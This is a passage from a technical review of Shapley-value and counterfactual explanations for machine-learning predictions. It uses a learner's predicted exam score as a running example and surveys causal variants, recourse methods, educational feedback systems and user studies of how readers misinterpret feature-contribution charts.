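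*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) argues that no explanation based only on data and a trained model can rule out this error, because recognising a collider takes causal knowledge. In the paper's example, a doctor tests blood glucose for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose. Ordinary Shapley values suggest that a carbohydrate-rich breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast could also explain a high reading.

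Their alternative, causal context Shapley or *cc-Shapley*, changes how the calculation handles the features that are already known. It asks how informative feature j is after someone has *set* the features in S to their values, where ordinary values treat those features as observed:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Y is the real outcome, and "do" means that someone sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. If we observe a module mark of 60 and a coursework mark of 70, we can work out that the exam mark was 50. If a clerk overwrites every module mark with 60, we can learn nothing about the exam from the module mark, and coursework becomes uninformative again.

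For this learner, cc-Shapley gives 0 for coursework and −5 for the module mark. These add up to −5, but the prediction is 10 points below average. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of additivity because the correction depends on treating the feature under study differently from the others. A college therefore could not simply put cc-Shapley values into a waterfall chart.

In a second example, which used simulated diabetes data, ordinary Shapley values linked a high body mass index with a lower risk of diabetes, while cc-Shapley linked it with a higher risk, as expected. The method needs the complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and it assumes no hidden confounders. It also requires two fitted models for every feature and every set of known features, so the original form is practical only for small problems.

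A nonzero cc-Shapley value is still not evidence that a feature affects the exam score. The method fixes the other features but only observes the one under study. In the quiz example, forum posts would get −1.6, the same as their conditional value, because they correlate with quizzes. Martin and Haufe keep such associations deliberately, because otherwise a symptom such as high glucose would get no credit for indicating a disease.

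### Four ways to add causal knowledge

Other researchers have built causal knowledge into breakdowns of the model's prediction. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the symmetry axiom, use conditional values, and average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the tutorial example, tutorials always come before practice problems, so they get full credit for the change in expected problems. The user needs only a partial order of the features.

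Frye, Rowat and Feige tried this on a model that predicts income from census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicted many of the later features.

The opposite order, with effects placed before their causes, shows whether a feature adds anything once its effects are known. In a simulation of university admissions, men and women applied to different departments, and one department admitted a larger share of its applicants. With department placed before gender, gender got a value of almost zero. In a second simulation, where unrecorded referrals also favoured men, gender got a clearly nonzero value.

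Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

Setting a feature changes the features it causes but not the features that cause it. This splits each contribution into a direct effect on the prediction and an indirect effect through other features. Interventional values leave out the indirect effect. The user supplies a partial causal order of the features and specifies which of the remaining correlations come from hidden common causes. If motivation alone linked tutorials with problems, the user could specify that, which is not possible with asymmetric values, and tutorials would get a contribution of 0.

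Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bicycle rental model's predictions for two days at about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. The interventional values were almost the same for both days, with most of the weight on temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues call the causal explanation more natural, but they did not test it on users.

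They also found that asymmetric values can change abruptly. For example, a model might return 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a value of 1/4. If the user declares that one feature precedes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even though neither feature affects the other. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that causal Shapley values make a cause look less important merely because the model also includes its effects. Their method, *Shapley Flow*, gives credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of the features. The same points can pass along several arrows in turn, so a reader can see both where an influence starts and which feature it enters the model through.

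Wang and colleagues explained a survival model's prediction for one person in a health survey. Age's contribution was −0.26 with conditional Shapley values, as if being older were protective, but +0.10 with interventional values and +0.16 with asymmetric values. The negative sign arose because the person was younger than their magnesium level suggested. Shapley Flow avoids this error but needs a complete causal graph, and the authors call the one they drew for the survey an oversimplification.

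*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the graph from data. The software finds pairs of variables that become unrelated once others are known, and uses the pattern to infer arrows. It then estimates the strength of each feature's effect on the outcome, multiplies the feature's contribution by its share of the total strength, and rescales the products so that they add up.

The table shows the results of the four methods for the learner at −1 on both tutorials and practice problems, whose predicted score is 5 points below average. The last column shows the result if the arrow between the two features in the graph points the wrong way.

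| Method | Causal knowledge needed | Correct arrow | Reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Partial order | Tutorials −3, problems −2 | Tutorials 0, problems −5 |
| Causal Shapley values | Partial order and hidden common causes | Tutorials −1.5, problems −3.5 | Tutorials 0, problems −5 |
| Shapley Flow | Complete graph | Tutorials to problems −3, problems to prediction −5 | Problems to tutorials 0, problems to prediction −5 |
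| Causal SHAP | Graph estimated from data | Tutorials −1.0, problems −4.0 | Tutorials 0, problems −5 |

With the reversed arrow, every method gives tutorials a contribution of zero, although they raise exam marks. Nobody could spot the mistake from the chart, because the contributions still add up, or from the learners' records, because both graphs imply the same correlations. Software that infers arrows from such records cannot determine the direction of this one without an extra assumption. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that wrong causal information cancels the benefit of their method, and ask users to have an expert in the subject check that information.

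The evidence for Causal SHAP is also weaker than its name suggests. In one simulation, smoking and stress raised both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, and coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee a contribution of 0, while Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95, and Ng and colleagues count the 1.95 as an error. But Kernel SHAP gives 0 to any feature the model ignores, so the trained model must have used coffee. Causal SHAP's 0 therefore correctly describes coffee's effect on cancer risk but misstates its role in the model's predictions.

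On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 and 0.627, and Kernel SHAP scored 0.855 and 0.626. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and the test measures prediction, not causation. Ng and colleagues also assume no hidden variables.

### A correct graph can still leave the quiz bar at −4

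All four methods explain the predicted score. In the quiz example, even if a user correctly specified that quizzes lead to forum posts and not the reverse, asymmetric values, causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow would still give quizzes −4, because the model's coefficient is 4. Their graphs cover only the model's features, which don't include motivation.

Causal SHAP would do no better. With motivation hidden, it would estimate the effect of quizzes as 4, when the true effect is 1. It would then weight the contributions by 6 and 4, although they already reflect those coefficients. This would lengthen the prior-grade bar to −6.9 and shorten the quiz bar to −3.1.

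*Do-Shapley values*, which Martin and Haufe compare with their own method, replace the model's output with the real outcome. For this learner they would be −6, −1 and 0, if someone could separate the effect of quizzes from that of motivation. They add up to −7, which takes the score from 60 to 53, but the predicted score is 50. The other 3 points come from the quiz count's link to motivation, which helps the prediction but is not an effect of quizzes. A breakdown therefore can't always both add up to the predicted score and show each feature's effect on the real score.

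### Conditions for a causal reading

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, prove when a change in the model's input indicates a cause in the world. They switch one yes-or-no feature on and off, keep the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the dataset. The average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, if four conditions hold:

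- The correlations in the data match the causal graph, with no effects that happen to cancel out.
- The model reproduces the outcome's probabilities exactly.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- The outcome does not cause any of the features.

In simulations that met these conditions, the features with nonzero averages matched the true causes almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues then hid some direct causes that had no links to any feature. For logistic regression with 40 variables, the match fell from 83% with two hidden causes to 70% with six.

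They also have a weaker theorem for data with hidden causes, which allows a feature that only stands in for a hidden cause. This may suit an expert checking whether a model makes sense, but it does not help a learner. For example, a quiz count that only reflected motivation would be allowed, even though doing more quizzes would not raise the learner's real score.

Even the strict theorem identifies direct causes without saying how large their effects are, and it concerns an average over people instead of one person's Shapley value. To read a quiz bar of −4 as 4 lost exam marks, a college needs to know more:

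- **Timing:** no feature in the model is a consequence of the exam result.
- **Confounding:** among learners who are alike on the other features, the quiz count is unrelated to every unmeasured cause of the exam mark. Hidden causes that have nothing to do with quizzes add noise but do not bias the bar.
- **Mediators:** the model contains no later step through which quizzes work. If it does, the bar shows only the part of the effect that bypasses that step.
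- **Accuracy:** the model has learned the effect of quizzes correctly and has not used a correlated feature in their place, as XGBoost did with advertising.
- **Calculation:** the contribution is interventional, and quizzes do not interact with other features in the model.

If all of these conditions hold, the −4 is the expected difference between this learner's exam mark and the average mark they would get with the background learners' quiz counts.

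The confounding condition is the hardest to check because it concerns things nobody recorded. Dillon and colleagues regard randomised experiments as the best solution. When a full experiment is impossible, they suggest sending encouragement to randomly chosen people, or comparing people just above and below a cut-off for receiving help.

Suppose the college decided by lottery how many quizzes each learner completed. Motivation would then be unrelated to the quiz count, and a model trained on the new records would be 60 + 6P + Q. The learner at −1 would see a quiz bar of −1, which is the true effect. But the model would predict exam marks less accurately than the old one, because a quiz count set by lottery can't be used to estimate motivation.

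## Can a learner use the breakdown to decide what to do?

A quiz lottery would show a college how much quizzes help on average, but a learner who sees the −4 halfway through term needs to decide what to do. Useful advice names something the learner can still change, by an amount they can manage in the time left. The change should raise the real score, and also the predicted score if the learner wants to get rid of a warning. The contribution alone doesn't show whether a change meets any of these conditions.

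Suppose one unit of Q is four quizzes and only two quizzes remain. The learner can add at most half a unit, which raises the predicted score by 2 points because the quiz coefficient is 4. If the true effect of a unit is 1 point, as in the example where motivation was the confounder, the expected exam mark rises by only half a point.

Typical features differ a great deal in what a learner can do about them:

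| Feature | Can the learner change it? | By how much? | Would the real score change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior grade | No | Not at all | Not applicable |
| Age | No | Not at all | Not applicable |
| Quizzes completed | Yes | Up to the number left | Only if the quizzes teach something |
| Logins | Yes | Almost without limit | Only if the learner studies once logged in |
| Late submissions | Only future ones | The count can stay the same but not fall | Yes, if late work loses marks; otherwise it depends on why the work is late |

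The table doesn't show how the prediction would change if an input changed, but anyone with access to the software can check this by entering the new value. Relearning last year's material could raise the exam mark without changing the prediction, because the recorded prior grade stays the same. A learner who already has three late submissions can't reduce that number to a cohort average of one, so a negative bar measured from that average includes points the learner can't gain.

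In *When Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Cohausz discusses a study by Mu and colleagues that took the most important feature in an explanation and suggested that the student change it. The suggestions generally matched what experts would have prescribed. But a student can't act on a suggestion to change their age, and even a sensible suggestion, such as reviewing some material, can fail. Cohausz imagines a model in which knowing earlier material predicts mastery of new material only because a previous course covered both. Reviewing the earlier material would then do little to help a student master the new material.

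### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

*Counterfactual explanations*, such as those DiCE produces, show a changed record that would get a better result. Suppose the platform warns everyone with a predicted score below 54. The learner at 50 could then ask for the smallest change that would remove the warning. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write this as

$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x'} \ \text{dist}(x', x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x') \neq h(x).$$

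Here x is the learner's record, h is the decision to warn or not, and dist is the distance between two records. Developers usually also require the new record to be plausible.

In the model 60 + 6P + 4Q, the nearest record without a warning has a prior grade 0.46 units higher and a quiz count 0.31 units higher. The learner cannot change the prior grade. *Recourse* means a change the person can make, so the search for it leaves out features such as prior grade and minimises effort instead of distance. With prior grade fixed, the quiz count has to rise by one unit, which is four quizzes. Only two quizzes remain, so the learner has no recourse through quizzes, and the −4 does not show this.

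A counterfactual that changes the model's prediction can still be poor advice. In Cohausz's example, a student is likely to drop out of one course while taking three others. Two of the others teach things that help with the first course, but all three add to his workload. SHAP would probably give all three a negative contribution. A counterfactual search might find that giving up one of the helpful courses changes the prediction, although he would do better to give up the unrelated one.

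Cohausz proposes starting with the features that SHAP or LIME lists, looking for the smallest set of changes that reverses the prediction, and then using theory and further analysis to work out the causes. The starting list may be too long, so a developer should not treat every nonzero bar as a candidate for advice. In a test on artificial data with eight irrelevant features, SHAP listed seven of them for at least one student, while LIME listed one. The test counted up to ten features per student, however small their contributions, so some of the seven may have had tiny bars.

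### When one change leads to others

Karimi and colleagues object to ordinary counterfactuals mainly because changing one thing often changes others. In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, and the two together are enough.

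Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. Moving a rice field uphill might improve the predicted yield if nothing else changed, but the air is cooler higher up, which may cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if the changed features have no effects on other features. They propose searching instead for the *action* that takes the least effort, using a causal model to compute each action's consequences.

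The course where tutorials help only by getting learners to work through practice problems shows how this works. The model there was 60 + 5W, with W = 0.6T + other influences, and a learner at −1 on both tutorials (T) and problems (W) had a predicted score of 55. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the learner's other influences from the record: −1 − 0.6 × (−1) = −0.4.
2. Set tutorials to the new value, for example the average of 0.
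3. Recalculate everything that follows: W = 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the predicted score is 60 − 2 = 58.

Attending an average number of tutorials therefore raises the predicted score by 3 points, although changing that input alone has no effect. Calculating this effect requires a causal model with the right equations and no hidden confounders, and a college rarely has such a model.

### Raising the prediction without raising the mark

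Recourse through actions is still meant to change the prediction, which may not change the exam mark. Suppose studying makes learners log in more often, but logging in teaches them nothing, and a model predicts a score of 60 + 5L, where L is the standardised number of logins. A learner with L = −1 who starts opening the course page every morning can raise L to 0 and the predicted score from 55 to 60, but their exam mark will stay the same.

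König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a change that produces a favourable prediction *acceptance* and a change that produces the favourable real outcome *improvement*. Acceptance without improvement is *gaming*. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that makes improvement likely enough:

$$\gamma(a) = P(Y = 1 \text{ after the action} \mid do(a), x)$$

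Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as passing the exam. Only the causes of Y can affect it, so the method's recommendations never include changing a symptom of Y.

König and colleagues compared this method with ordinary counterfactuals and with causal recourse aimed at the prediction, using four simulated or partly simulated datasets. One dataset represented hiring. A degree and work experience made applicants better programmers, and better programmers were more active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Both older methods advised applicants only to polish their GitHub profiles, for instance by adding contributions. In the three datasets where people could easily game the prediction, almost nobody who followed the older methods' advice improved. The new method recommended a degree or more experience, which took more effort but reliably led to both improvement and acceptance.

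Gaming also tended to fail when the model changed. König and colleagues trained other models on the same data with similar accuracy, and those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older methods' advice. Improvement-focused advice was almost unaffected. Logging in every morning could stop helping the learner for a similar reason. If enough others do it too, logins stop indicating study, and a model trained on the next cohort will give them less weight.

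Under the method's assumptions, a high chance of improvement also guarantees a minimum chance of acceptance. If the model accepts anyone with a score above t, that chance is at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 50%, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. But the experiments supplied the correct causal knowledge, while real use requires either the full causal equations or a causal graph with no unobserved confounders. If motivation were unobserved, this method would overstate the effect of quizzes, as Causal SHAP did.

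König and colleagues also distinguish recourse from contesting a prediction, which requires an explanation that is true to the model. A faithful breakdown can help a learner contest a score. For example, a learner who sees a large negative bar for late submissions, and knows that the platform counted an approved extension as late, can ask the college to correct the record.

### Why a single list cannot always give a direction

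Similar learners should presumably get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method of giving each feature one number can guarantee this and also always point to a change that works. They read the numbers as a direction, so a positive number means "raise this feature" and a negative one means "lower it". A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a change within a person's reach would give a good enough result, the numbers point towards such a change. It is *robust* if small differences between people never cause a jump in the numbers.

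When a model's curve dips in the middle, the number for a feature cannot both show every learner a useful direction of change and vary without jumps. Suppose a model predicts 50 + 4s², where s is the standardised length of a learner's study sessions, so that very short and very long sessions both go with high scores. Learners want at least 4 more points and can change s by up to 2 units. Those below −0.75 can succeed only by shortening their sessions, and those above 0.75 only by lengthening them. In between, either works. To show the right direction, the number for session length must be negative for the first group and positive for the second. If it never jumps, it must pass through 0 somewhere in between, where it gives the learner no direction even though either change would work.

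Under mild conditions on what people want and can change, some continuous model causes this conflict for every method. The theorem covers counterfactual explanations and any other explanation that is a list of numbers, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems concerned complete and linear methods. It does not show how many learners are near such a point. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to have such points, and they would give up robustness before recourse. They also suggest offering several options instead of one. In this example, the learner would be told that either shorter or longer sessions would raise the prediction.

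SHAP itself can fail to show a user what to change. In one test, a website accepted a profile photo only if the person and the background differed enough in brightness. The user could have fixed one rejected photo by darkening the background, but SHAP gave every pixel almost the same tiny negative value, which didn't single out the background. Darkening the whole photo evenly would leave the contrast unchanged, and the photo would still be rejected.

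Linear models can avoid the conflict because each coefficient has the same sign for every learner. In an ordinary Shapley breakdown, a feature's sign can differ between learners, as with the quiz bars of −4 and +4.

### Comparing the learner with those just above the line

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* presents Counterfactual SHAP, which keeps the bar chart but changes the background data. It compares each person with similar people who received the favourable prediction, by default the 100 nearest in the training data. It also adds an arrow to each feature, pointing from the person's value towards that group's average.

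Suppose that, among learners with predicted scores of at least 54, those closest to ours average −0.8 on prior grade and +0.2 on quizzes. The base value is 60 − 4.8 + 0.8 = 56, and the contributions become 6 × (−1 + 0.8) = −1.2 for prior grade and 4 × (−1 − 0.2) = −4.8 for quizzes. Quizzes now have the longest bar, and the arrow beside them points up. This chart is more helpful than the one showing −6 and −4. It still attributes part of the gap to prior grade, which the learner can't change, but a developer could avoid that by choosing neighbours with the same prior grade.

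The paper tested Counterfactual SHAP with XGBoost models on two loan datasets and one about wine quality, using up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions from each. Simulated users changed only the few features with the largest unfavourable contributions, in the direction of the arrows, until the prediction reversed. The paper measured their effort as the total change in percentile rank. Compared with SHAP using any of three ordinary backgrounds, Counterfactual SHAP reduced effort more often than it increased it on all three datasets. The advantage tended to grow when users could change more features.

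Some of that advantage may come from the arrows, because counterfactual SHAP fitted them to each person, while ordinary SHAP gave everyone the same direction for each feature, based on that feature's correlation with the outcome. The users were also simulated by rules in a program. As in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, features changed without affecting one another, and nobody checked whether the changes would lead to a real outcome.

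### Systems that turn contributions into advice

Educational systems that put a recommendation next to a prediction also have to turn an explanation of the score into advice. *Explaining Student Performance Prediction and Generating Personalized Actionable Feedback* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on an XGBoost model, which was trained on demographic details, assessments and online behaviour from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The system uses SHAP to find the features that most influence each student's prediction, then maps them to feedback in order of priority. The abstract offers case studies of at-risk and high-performing students as evidence, but doesn't mention measuring whether following the feedback helped. A system would have to remove any demographic feature from the top of such a list before using the list as advice.

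Ouassil, Jebbeari and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Actionable Explainability for MOOC Dropout Intervention Using Clickstream Learning Analytics*, spell out each step of their framework, L-AXAI, which is meant for large open online courses:

1. A model estimates each learner's risk of dropping out from 72 features covering four weeks of activity.
2. For every learner with a risk of at least 50%, SHAP calculates the contributions, and the software picks the changeable feature that raises the risk most.
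3. A table turns that feature into a message. For low problem activity, the learner gets a suggestion to try one or two practice problems.

The researchers wrote the table themselves, drawing on the literature, and call its messages candidates that instructors still need to review. The software never reruns the model to check whether the suggested activity would lower the predicted risk.

In a test on 2015 competition data, the framework produced 13,237 messages, and about three quarters told learners to move on to the next part of the course. Ouassil and colleagues attribute this partly to their rule of using only the top feature and partly to correlation between features. They had removed a feature for variety of activity in week 2 because it nearly duplicated the one for navigation, so the navigation feature may have received credit for both. If they had kept the variety feature instead,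 many learners could have received a different message.

Timing is a more basic problem. By Ouassil and colleagues' counts, 98% of the messages came from features for week 1 or week 2, and only 42 messages came from week 4. The model needs all four weeks of data, so those early weeks are over before it can make a prediction. A learner who opens the next page today cannot change the week 2 count behind the message. Opening it might help the learner stay, but the Shapley contribution is not evidence that it would.

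Two learners in the test data had identical records, so they had the same Shapley contributions and the same estimated dropout risk, 96%. Only one dropped out. Ouassil and colleagues conclude that click data don't capture factors such as goals, motivation and time pressure, any of which might also determine whether a message helps. They did not test the messages with learners or instructors.

*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Feedback and Intelligent Action Recommendations* describes a dashboard that Afzaal, Nouri and colleagues gave to students on a distance-learning programming course at Stockholm University. The dashboard uses LIME instead of SHAP. A model trained on 157 earlier students predicts whether a student will score above 75% on the next assignment or quiz, and LIME finds the features that most influence that prediction. Because LIME doesn't show how large a change is needed, the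 software then alters those features in small steps until the model predicts a score above 75%. The student sees progress circles and a list of videos, exercises and other tasks, each marked with a priority.

This search accounts for the size of the change and the model's response to it, which L-AXAI leaves out. It does not show that the tasks raise marks. Of 56 students on the course, 34 used the dashboard at least once, and 85% of them were positive about the recommendations. The number of recommendations a student followed correlated with their exam score (0.86). Among 20 users, scores rose significantly between two quizzes (p = 0.0001), while the change for 20 non-users narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

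Afzaal and colleagues conclude that the dashboard improved performance, but students chose whether to use it and how much of its advice to follow. Motivated students would probably complete more of the recommended tasks, just as they completed more quizzes in the earlier example, and they would probably do better in the exam even without a dashboard. Testing each group separately also doesn't show that one improved more than the other. Afzaal and colleagues acknowledge that the dashboard cannot show whether following a recommendation improved a student's knowledge. To measure the dashboard's effect, the university would have to offer it to a randomly chosen half of the class and compare the exam marks of everyone in both halves, including students who never opened it.

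## What do readers wrongly infer from feature contributions?

Readers often draw unsupported conclusions from feature contributions, and researchers have recorded three main kinds of mistake. The table gives an example of each, using the learner who is at −1 on every feature and whose chart shows −4 beside quizzes.

| Mistake | What the learner might conclude | Evidence from readers of Shapley values |
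|---|---|---|
| From one case to all cases | "Anyone with a quiz count like mine loses 4 points" | Tests with 147 lay people and 22 technical users |
| From a contribution to the effect of a change | "The bar is negative, so a higher quiz count would raise my predicted score" | Interviews with nine lay people |
| From the model to the world | "Doing few quizzes will cost me 4 marks in the exam" | Published papers by business researchers |

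In the linear model, the first two conclusions are true, but readers cannot tell from the chart that the model is linear. The third can be false even in a linear model, as it was when motivation accounted for 3 of the 4 points. The evidence on the third mistake among lay readers comes from counterfactual explanations, not Shapley values. The studies asked people about loans, house prices, salaries and health risks, and none involved learners looking at their own predicted grades.

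### From one case to all cases

In the model with an interaction, 60 + 6P + 4Q + 4PQ, the learner at −1 on both prior grade and quizzes sees a contribution of −2 for quizzes. A friend with the same quiz count but a prior grade of +1 has a predicted score of 58 and sees a contribution of −6 for quizzes. Each breakdown is correct only for the person it describes. If the learner concludes that a low quiz count lowers everyone's predicted score by 2 points, the learner's own chart will not reveal the mistake.

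Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people can work out how a model behaves in general from Shapley breakdowns of individual cases. They suspected an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands something until one has to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002, after finding that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices and natural phenomena once they had tried to explain them.

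Participants in the Shapley study played private lenders on a loan website. A table showed them 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default that a random forest had predicted from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents. A feature's cell was red if the feature raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could load more requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted for it.

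Forty people from a university mailing list took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers, who all had degrees, took part on their own. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. The study had five steps:

1. The crowd workers studied the predictions without any explanations. The moderated group skipped this step.
2. Everyone explored the table with the Shapley values for up to ten minutes.
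3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
4. They answered eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges a predicted risk would fall into, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk.
5. They saw the correct answers.

After each step, participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | No explanations | Shapley values | After writing | After the test | After seeing the answers |
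|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.33 | 4.75 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 3.64 |
| Moderated group | – | 4.60 | 3.95 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the moderated group 2.85. Someone guessing would on average get a fifth of the first six questions and a third of the other two right, or 1.86 in total, so both groups beat chance by only about one question. The crowd workers' ratings hardly changed until they saw the answers, and then 72 of the 107 lowered theirs. The crowd workers had spent less than four minutes on average exploring the Shapley values, compared with almost ten in the moderated group.

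The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 is weak evidence that Shapley values make people feel they understand more, because participants always saw the explanations second, and some of the rise may come from spending more time with the table. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations helped people predict the model's output. The test may also have required more understanding than participants had claimed, since a rating of 4 meant only that they understood the relative importance of the features.

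The final drop is also hard to interpret, because most people would lower their rating after learning that they had answered five of eight questions wrong. The moderated group gives clearer evidence of the illusion, because their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote down how the model worked, before they had any feedback.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments show how participants generalised. One decided that credit history had the same effect regardless of the other features, then found an exception. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas having a high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Others assumed that a feature's effect must keep going in one direction as its value rises, and called the model illogical when the number of dependents did not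 fit this pattern. The earlier model in which predicted scores rise with study hours and then fall would not fit it either.

Technical training doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave SHAP explanations to 22 people with experience in machine learning or data science, and LIME explanations to 24 others. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. Participants studied three homes with explanations, then answered questions about two more, gaining 2 points for each correct answer and losing 1 for each wrong one. The average total was 13.73 for SHAP and 11.42 for LIME, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

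SHAP users scored 8.18 on the first home but 5.55 on the second, for which the model was less confident. Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP is harder to understand near a model's decision boundary, where a small change could change the predicted class. The study used only one home of each kind, so something else about the second home could have caused the drop. Participants' sense of difficulty often didn't match their performance. Of the 20 who compared the two homes, 15 found the first one harder, yet none of those 15 had answered the questions about the second one correctly.

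Participants next predicted the model's output for two homes that it had put in the wrong price class. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 attempts and LIME users in 20 of 48. Random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time. Both groups did better after seeing explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactual cases, but they were answering the same questions about the same two homes, so practice may explain part of the gain.

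Eight SHAP users also complained that the scale changed from chart to chart. The software drew a long bar even when every contribution was small, and the users had mistaken long bars for large contributions. A learner who compares this week's breakdown with last week's could make the same mistake, because bars of equal length might stand for 1 point in one chart and 10 in the other.

Readers can also make the opposite inference, from a chart of the whole dataset to a single case. The SHAP software can produce such a chart by averaging the sizes of the individual contributions, ignoring their signs. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls this a makeshift solution, because methods that explain single predictions are not designed to give an overall view of a model. The quiz contributions of −2 for the learner and −6 for the friend have an average size of 4, which is not the size of either contribution.

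### From a contribution to the effect of a change

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card before. Each interview lasted over an hour. Participants saw a SHAP chart for Alex, an invented applicant for a higher credit limit, whom a neural network had given a score of 31. Using only the chart, they answered four questions:

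- Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score?
- Did the current value of a given feature raise or lower the score?
- If that feature increased and nothing else changed, would the score go up or down?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

Participants generally got the first two questions right, and both can be answered from the chart. The other two can't, but four of the nine participants used the sign and size of a contribution to work out what would happen if the feature changed. Three participants, including two of those four, took the signs as advice on what Alex should do. One of the three reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them".

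The rule that a negative bar means a learner should increase that feature fails whenever a high value lowers the prediction. A learner with three late submissions, in a cohort that averages one, will probably see a negative bar because the count is too high. Following the rule would mean handing in more work late. Learners can spot this mistake when the label is "late submissions", but they are less likely to notice it with features such as "average session length" or "days between logins", where they may not know which direction helps.

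Nine interviews can show that people make this mistake but not how common it is. The questions may also have encouraged it, because asking what Alex could change suggests that the chart contains an answer. However, a learner with a disappointing prediction is likely to ask the same question unprompted.

The participants had similar trouble with two other kinds of explanation, so the problem isn't specific to Shapley values. Seven of them assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. All nine tried to judge importance from curves showing how the score would change with each feature, for example by looking for the steepest curve. They also expected the trends in Alex's curves to hold for other applicants. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they leave out details for simplicity, including some that readers need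 to know what they can conclude. Readers then make their own assumptions about what is missing.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these assumptions, even though the set contained the answer to every question. Participants often kept using the explanation they liked best. One person who had judged importance from the curves saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying further explanations didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people why the first chart could not answer their questions.

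Some of the same researchers had earlier run a larger experiment with a different kind of chart. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people in the United Kingdom on four types of explanation. One was *global feature importance*, a bar chart of how much a model relies on each feature overall, with no plus or minus signs. The models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, both predicted whether someone had a high risk of a disease.

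For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, such as which feature was the most important. The other was about something it left out. For the logistic regression's importance chart, the second statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The chart's unsigned bars didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

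With the importance chart, 68% of people were right about the stated information. On the unstated information, they did significantly worse than with counterfactual explanations, where only 39% were right. Across all four explanations, "cannot infer" was the right answer four times in eight, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. People who did well on the stated information did not do significantly better on the unstated information.

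When the importance chart left information unstated, people who answered questions about it wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly (p < 0.001), whereas the reverse was true for stated information. This may be partly because unsure people tend to pick "cannot infer", which was the correct answer for unstated information. However, Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average. Some people may also have answered from what they knew about diabetes, since it is medically plausible that a higher body mass index increases the risk.

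These percentages don't apply to a Shapley breakdown of one learner's score, because the importance chart described a whole model and had no signs, while a Shapley chart shows whether each feature raised or lowered one prediction. Plus and minus signs might make people more likely to read a bar as showing which way to change a feature, as in the interviews about Alex, but the experiment could not test that. The experiment does show that people can read a simple bar chart correctly and still be confident in wrong conclusions about what the chart leaves out.

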